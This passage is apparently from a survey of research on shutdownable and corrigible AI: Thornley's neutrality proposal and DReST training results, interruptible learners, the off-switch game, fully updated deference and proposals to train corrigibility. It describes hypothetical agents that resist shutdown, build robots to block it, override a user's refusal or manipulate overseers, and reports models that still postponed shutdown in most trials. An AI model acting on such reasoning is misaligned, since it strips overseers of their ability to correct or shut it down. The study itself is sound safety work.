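An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and allows it. This result depends on resistance leaving the agent with fewer paperclips, which Thornley thinks is almost always the case, since the time and computing power used to resist could have gone into making them. He admits that the agent might happen to build its factory on top of the button, or might take having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips.

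Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the agent should give up a dollar now for three later if it might be shut down before then. With some further conditions, Thornley derives an agent that adds up its expected utility for each length of life, using weights the designers can set and ignoring how likely each length is. This looks much like utility mixing, with fixed weights on lengths of life instead of on "press" and "no press". It also has an advantage over Armstrong's agents, which act as if they will never be shut down and so invest for the long term even when they are about to be switched off.

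Fixed weights bring back the problem of managing the news, as Thornley acknowledges. In one of his cases, the agent will earn $2 in the first two steps, and a coin toss decides whether a third step would bring it $3 more or nothing. People will probably shut it down before the third step if the $3 is on offer. The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only in that case. The $3 is then on offer in a larger share of the cases where shutdown comes late, so the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33. Its earnings given an early shutdown stay at $2, so it builds the robot.

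Thornley answers that the agent would have to bind itself in advance to resist shutdown. Once it has seen the coin, resisting costs something and gains it nothing it values, so it allows shutdown. Binding itself also costs something, and the agent won't build the robot if it costs $1. But $1 is a high price for a stake of $3, and if the two lengths count equally, the agent will still build any robot that costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that the agent will use the cheapest method, which will probably be obvious, because hiding takes effort and the agent doesn't care that being caught would get it shut down. This helps only if somebody is watching and the cheapest method isn't also hard to notice.

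The same indifference to being caught makes the agent reckless. In one example, it can earn $1 from honest work or $2 from theft, and it gets another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft carries a 99 percent chance of early shutdown, and honest work a 1 percent chance. The agent steals, even though honest work would earn $100 on average and theft only $3. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, which they could not do with an agent that resists.

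Some philosophers object that incomplete preferences are unstable. Someone could lead the agent through a series of trades that ends with it paying for something it could have had for free, and the agent might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some call that irrational, but designers only need to be able to train an agent to behave this way.

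Successors remain a weak point because POST doesn't guarantee that they will accept shutdown. A POST agent will build new agents if doing so looks good for every length of life. Thornley expects it to copy itself, because building different agents would give it an alignment problem of its own, and the copies would be as neutral as the original. His prediction is plausible for a language model, but less so for the software of a bulldozer.

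### Training results

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) introduced a reward function called DReST to train such agents. The agent faces the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and its reward shrinks each time it chooses a length of life it has chosen before. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. Small agents that collected coins on a grid learned to do this.

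*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. An October update replaced the language-model results because the earlier ones had depended partly on the order of the options. On new grids, agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly at random. Agents with a conventional reward scored 0. To the team's surprise, the DReST agents also collected 11 to 17 percent more of the coins available for their chosen length. Four language models scored 0.65 to 0.88 for neutrality after DReST training, compared with at most 0.06 after conventional training.

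A harder test is whether this still holds when the model can give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. In one prompt, the model is writing a legal brief and can spend time on a script that makes early shutdown less likely. This would lower the brief's score by 2 points no matter when shutdown happens, but raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent should always decline. The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted such offers, including a separate set with a small expected gain.

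| Model | Conventional training | DReST | Conventional, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

All the figures moved in the right direction, but in the main test the models still gave something up to postpone shutdown in 66 to 93 percent of their answers. Extra randomness doesn't explain the change, because it would pull the figures towards 50 percent, and two of them fell below that. The models still took the action at least 94 percent of the time when it improved their score for some length of life and lowered it for none.

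Thorstad points out that the researchers measure performance relative to how long the model runs before shutdown, which makes the method look better than it is. One training prompt offers a data analysis worth 5 points with an early shutdown or 9 with a late one. A model that chooses each option half the time gets the maximum usefulness score but averages 7 points, when it could always get 9. The researchers plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense. They have also yet to test the proposal's underlying assumption that POST is easier to instil reliably than good goals are.

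### Interruptible learners

DReST rewards an agent for being neutral. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) has the weaker aim of keeping interruptions from teaching an agent to avoid them. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its example is a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them in the warehouse. When it rains, as it often does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers never meant the rain to count against going out.

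Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour, such as forcing it to stand still, rather than as an event in its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated takeovers, it comes to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The probability of a takeover starts below 1 and rises towards it, because an agent that people always stop at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it.

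Whether a learner meets this standard depends on how it values the situations it passes through. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate for an action towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ discounts later rewards. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the next action it actually takes, including one that an interruption forces on it. Suppose a state is worth 10 if nobody interrupts the agent there and 2 if somebody does, that people interrupt half of its visits, and that a detour around the state is worth 8. Sarsa learns that the state is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2, or 6, and takes the detour. Q-learning learns that standing still there is a poor action, but goes on valuing the state by the best action available. It keeps the value at 10 and doesn't take the detour.

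Sarsa needs only a small fix. After an interruption, the agent updates its estimate using an action drawn from its own normal policy instead of the one it was forced to take. As it explores less over time, its estimate for the state also approaches 10. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every learning algorithm has such an easy fix, and they are doubtful about policy-search methods, which include the method used to fine-tune the language models above.

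The paper also considers AIXI, an idealized agent that plans over every environment a computer could simulate, but that no real computer could run. Arbital reports that AIXI is interruptible because it plans on the assumption that its future self will take the best action. But the paper calls AIXI "not a good candidate", since without extra exploration it may never learn to act optimally, and proves the result for a related agent that explores more. That proof covers only deterministic environments, and shows that the agent's shortfall vanishes on average over time.

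Some news reports treated the paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem. Arbital objects that these learners are interruptible because they fail to account for interruptions. Q-learning and AIXI can't represent an interruption, so they can't predict one, and with only a small change Sarsa doesn't account for them either. Arbital adds that, to its knowledge, neither author claimed to have solved the general problem. But they went further than this suggests by offering their idealized agent as a "counter-example" to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. Their agent is a counterexample only if a superintelligent agent would also fail to account for interruptions.

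GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* (2017), a copy of another Arbital page, explains why it might not. The method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. Before it is ever switched off, an agent that understands its situation can work out that being off would stop it from reaching its goal. Orseau and Armstrong's agents also can't edit themselves. An agent that could, and that knew about the code that makes it interruptible, would have no reason to keep that code.

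## Uncertainty about its own goals, and the hard problem of corrigibility

Interruptible learners tolerate interruptions because they don't anticipate them. A more ambitious hope is for an agent that foresees someone pressing its off button and still accepts it, because the press is evidence about the agent's own goal.

To get this, designers would give the agent moral uncertainty. It would have several candidate utility functions, a probability that each is the right one, and a rule connecting the right one to what people do. If the agent starts on a plan and its programmers move to press the shutdown button, it should conclude that the plan serves the wrong function. It would then accept shutdown for the same reason they want it. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares this to telling an AI to maximize whatever its owner has written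 on a piece of paper locked in a safe deposit box. The AI guesses paperclips and makes a few, but stops when the owner tells it that the paper says something else.

### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model called the off-switch game. A robot is supposed to maximize a person's utility but is unsure how much utility, U, a certain action would bring. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide.

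In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the game with an example of Russell's. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice wants the hotel and says yes, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

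Asking helps because Alice filters out the bad cases. In general,

E[utility of deferring] = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring never scores worse than the better of the other two options, and it scores strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even for a very confident robot, though it gains less. If U's range is −10 to 90, booking scores 40 and deferring scores 40.5.

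The proof assumes that the person approves the action exactly when it is good for them, that the robot is certain of this, and that asking has no downside.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that an uncertain AI may prefer shutdown to guessing, but points out that the AI has another option. Suppose it has narrowed its possible goals to A and B, each 50 percent likely to be right. If it knew which was right, it could score at most 1. People know which is right, but they are less capable than the AI.

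| Plan | Score if A is right | Score if B is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Compromise between A and B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shut down and leave things to people | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people, then optimize | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row changes the AI's choice from shutting down to resisting, because the AI can learn what people know by studying them and then use that knowledge better than they would. It has a reason to stay on as soon as it can predict that it will learn the right goal later, even if it hasn't finished learning.

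Even without the last row, the AI shuts down only if people would go on to achieve the right goal well enough. If the candidate goals were making paperclips and making staples, filling the universe with half paperclips and half staples would satisfy either goal better than anything people would plausibly do. A wider range of candidate goals strengthens the case for shutdown, because a compromise that suits them all is harder to find.

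Once the AI has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and behaves like an agent with a fixed utility function. If that function isn't what people want, the original problem returns. The AI also has reason to stop people from changing its learning rule. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its programmers argue that it should let them switch it off, since it doesn't know what that colour is. The AI asks them, learns that it is red, and proceeds to fill the universe with red paperclips.

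Making the AI believe that it can't discover its goal by observation would remove its reason to study people, but also its reason to defer to them. The AI in the example shuts down because people pursue A if A is right and B if B is right. If their behaviour depends on the right goal in this way, the AI can learn the goal by watching them.

Designers might instead have the AI believe that people's behaviour is ambiguous because their actions serve A and B equally well. But then a good compromise between A and B exists, and a more capable AI could probably carry it out better than people can. If nothing people do is connected to the right goal, the AI has no reason to leave matters to them.

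### How reliable the person has to be

Russell rejected the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that the paperclip AI starts with probabilities that rule out what people really want, which is a mistake designers can avoid. Even if designers ruled out the true utility function but allowed one that was only 0.1 percent different, he argued, people would probably do far better with the AI than without it. Russell also defended giving an AI a method for finding human values instead of the values themselves. He compared this to writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, which is progress even if no roots have been worked out.

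Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves, but he expects every rule that anyone knows how to state to end up far from those values. A rule that worked would produce a "sovereign", an AI that people could safely leave to act on its own judgement. That AI still wouldn't be corrigible, because if the programmers had left out a line of code, it wouldn't let them add it.

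Russell also argued that "keep observing" is just another action in the off-switch game, so the AI should propose it and let people refuse, unless it is certain what they will decide. He is right about the game, where pressing the off switch is an infallible verdict on whatever the AI proposes, including a plan to learn more. But in Arbital's example, a press shows only that the AI has been pursuing the wrong goal. If the AI expects a score of 0.95 by carrying on and 0.6 if people proceed without it, it would expect well-informed people to let it carry on. If they refuse, it may conclude that they have made a mistake.

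Neth shows that even a small chance of error can stop a robot from deferring to people. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, but with probability ε the robot gets the wrong answer from her, perhaps because it mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε points on average. If ε is above about 1.2 percent, this is less than the 40 points for booking at once, so the robot books without asking. At 2 percent, a robot that was free to ignore her answer would book even after hearing "no", because the booking would still be worth about 2.8 points on average. A robot can therefore want to learn from people without being willing to obey them.

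Neth argues that a robot's refusal to defer to someone unreliable is reasonable only if the robot started with reasonable probabilities. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get such details right.

A robot might even choose not to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but his proof covers agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent may avoid information if it gives extra weight to the worst case, because the information could be misleading, or if it doubts its own updating. Neth thinks an advanced AI should have such doubts, since it is a physical system that can go wrong.

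Some defenders of the scheme answer that a good reasoner is never fully updated. If people suddenly became desperate to switch it off, it should suspect that it had overlooked something they might want, and look for new candidate goals. This would help if the AI can add to its list of candidates and doesn't settle on the simpler explanation that people are confused. An AI that can only shift probability among the goals on its original list would never reach one that its designers left out.

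Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define good behaviour directly, without assuming that it comes from uncertainty. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It makes sure that the person asks whenever shutdown would be better than letting it continue.
- It keeps shutdown from doing harm on average, so it can't escape by making itself indispensable.

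The person's expected utility is then provably at least 0, the neutral level. The second condition goes beyond causal versions of indifference such as Olah and Taylor's, which prepare the agent for shutdown but give it no incentive to keep people properly informed. The definition still allows some manipulation. For example, an agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power if it also cured cancer and left them better off overall. To follow the definition, the agent also has to judge what is good for the person, which is much of what designers don't know how to specify.

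### The hard problem

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes an agent that thinks about itself the way its programmers do. The programmers regard the agent as incomplete and suspect that its design contains errors that they could see and it could not. They also suspect that if it calculates an enormous utility for some drastic action, the calculation may be one of those errors. The agent would share these suspicions and check its plans with the programmers. It would do so even when it had predicted their answer, since the prediction might be wrong too.

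Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude. An agent with several candidate utility functions averages over them and takes the action with the highest average score. If the right function depends on the programmers, a sufficiently advanced agent might take them apart down to the molecules to learn everything about them, then update its estimate and act on it. It never doubts the formula that connects the programmers to its goal. Giving it several formulas with a probability for each doesn't help, because it would average over those as well.

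A reader asks whether the agent would leave the programmers alone if it expected almost every outcome to score minus a billion. The reader suspects that the agent would then take only small steps until it was more certain of its goal. The agent might be safer in the meantime, but it would still have a reason to become more certain, and it would become less cautious once it did.

Arbital compares the belief such an agent would need with Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. Similarly, the agent would have to believe that any conclusion it reaches about its goal will be wrong, even after it takes this warning into account, and that shutting down is the only exception. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but it isn't clear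 that any yields reasoning designers could use.

The hard problem may still have a fairly simple answer. Human values are full of detail, but the idea of deferring to a maker who can correct you might be the same for aliens building an AI, or for one AI building another. An agent might learn this idea by imagining that it is prone to errors and building its own AI, and asking how it would want that AI to behave.

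Developers might be able to train the principle into an agent, possibly without much data, even if nobody can state it precisely enough to check it. Arbital calls relying on this "unnerving". An agent that seems corrigible while it is less capable than people might draw extreme conclusions from the same principle once it is more intelligent, and it's hard to imagine a test thorough enough to rule this out. The page recommends keeping specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the agent wouldn't remove, and treating the general principle as a second line of defence.

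In a comment under Arbital's *Utility indifference*, one reader uses the hard problem to criticize the work on buttons. The reader says that corrigibility was supposed to be studied because of a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knows how to model. In the reader's view, indifference has nothing to do with humility, however well it works, and deals only with "some of the symptoms" of the underlying problem. The reader suggests two more natural solutions to the switch problem that would probably work if the rest of alignment were solved: a proper treatment of uncertainty about values, and an agent that adopts its users' own preferences about shutdown.

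The criticism is fair, but resistance to shutdown is worth preventing even though it is a symptom of a deeper problem. Making the AI uncertain about its values runs into the problem of fully updated deference unless the AI learns the right values. The other suggestion doesn't depend on the AI staying ignorant, so it avoids this particular objection.

### Whether training can produce corrigibility

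The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a similar approach in a 2017 post called *Corrigibility*. He proposes agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. When the overseer presses the off button, such an agent switches off because the overseer wants it to. The agent only has to predict that people want the button to work and don't want to be misled, which doesn't require a very accurate picture of human values. Christiano expects smarter agents to predict this better.

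He also argues that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction". An agent that maximizes a slightly wrong utility function will build successors with the same error. But a corrigible agent that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want the error fixed, so it helps to fix it and builds successors that do the same. Developers would only have to get close enough to corrigibility for this correction to start.

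Christiano doesn't share the fear, raised on Arbital, that a trained agent will one day reconsider the principle and reach an extreme conclusion. He expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule it looks up and reinterprets. But he concedes that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of learning. His argument therefore depends on the agent learning the right goal. An agent that has learned "do what the overseer wants" will welcome a correction, but one that has learned "do what earned approval in training" may not, and the two could behave identically until a new situation led them to act differently.

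In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen criticizes the basin metaphor. He describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about engineering, in which people test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. Corrigibility keeps the agent from interfering with that work, but somebody still has to find and understand the faults.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants developers to train an AI with corrigibility as its only goal. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, the AI would have no moral values and no separate goal of being harmless, and training would reward it for being willing, for example, to shut itself down or give up power. Harms worries that current training also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources, even if developers don't intend it to. Without a second goal, the AI would have nothing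 to protect from correction, but it would also have no values of its own to stop it from serving a malicious owner.

Harms has since found serious flaws in his proposal. His mathematical definition of corrigibility would give an agent an incentive to ruin the universe, and he now thinks that the basin metaphor hides a critical difficulty. Developers could still train for corrigibility by example, but they would have no sound definition to check the result against. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reply to Harms, recommends the opposite approach, in which researchers would cut corrigibility down to a bare minimum and try to solve that, instead of listing everything it should include.

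Aran Nayebi (2026) keeps the agent's other goals but ranks them. His agent has five separate utility functions, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task, in that order. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss in deference. This settles how much of its normal goal an agent should give up to stay correctable, which Soares and colleagues had left open.

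Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in a one-round off-switch game where it sees only part of the situation. For longer tasks, including ones where the agent creates new agents, he proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This bound assumes that training gets each utility function almost right and that the agent plans almost optimally. Critics of training doubt the first assumption most, especially for an agent more capable than any developers have tested.

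MIRI's pessimism about corrigibility comes partly from its workshops' failure to solve the switch problem. Raemon, a forum user who worked on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recalls in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that an earlier draft discussed the technical intuitions MIRI had gained. He thinks MIRI's high confidence can be justified, but that readers are right to be wary of it unless someone addresses their doubts directly. The workshops are good evidence that a suitable utility function is hard to write down, but weaker evidence that corrigibility is hard to train, since a model might learn to defer without anyone knowing a formula for deference.

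Developers already ask their models to accept shutdown. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down, though they may object openly. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 requires models to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.
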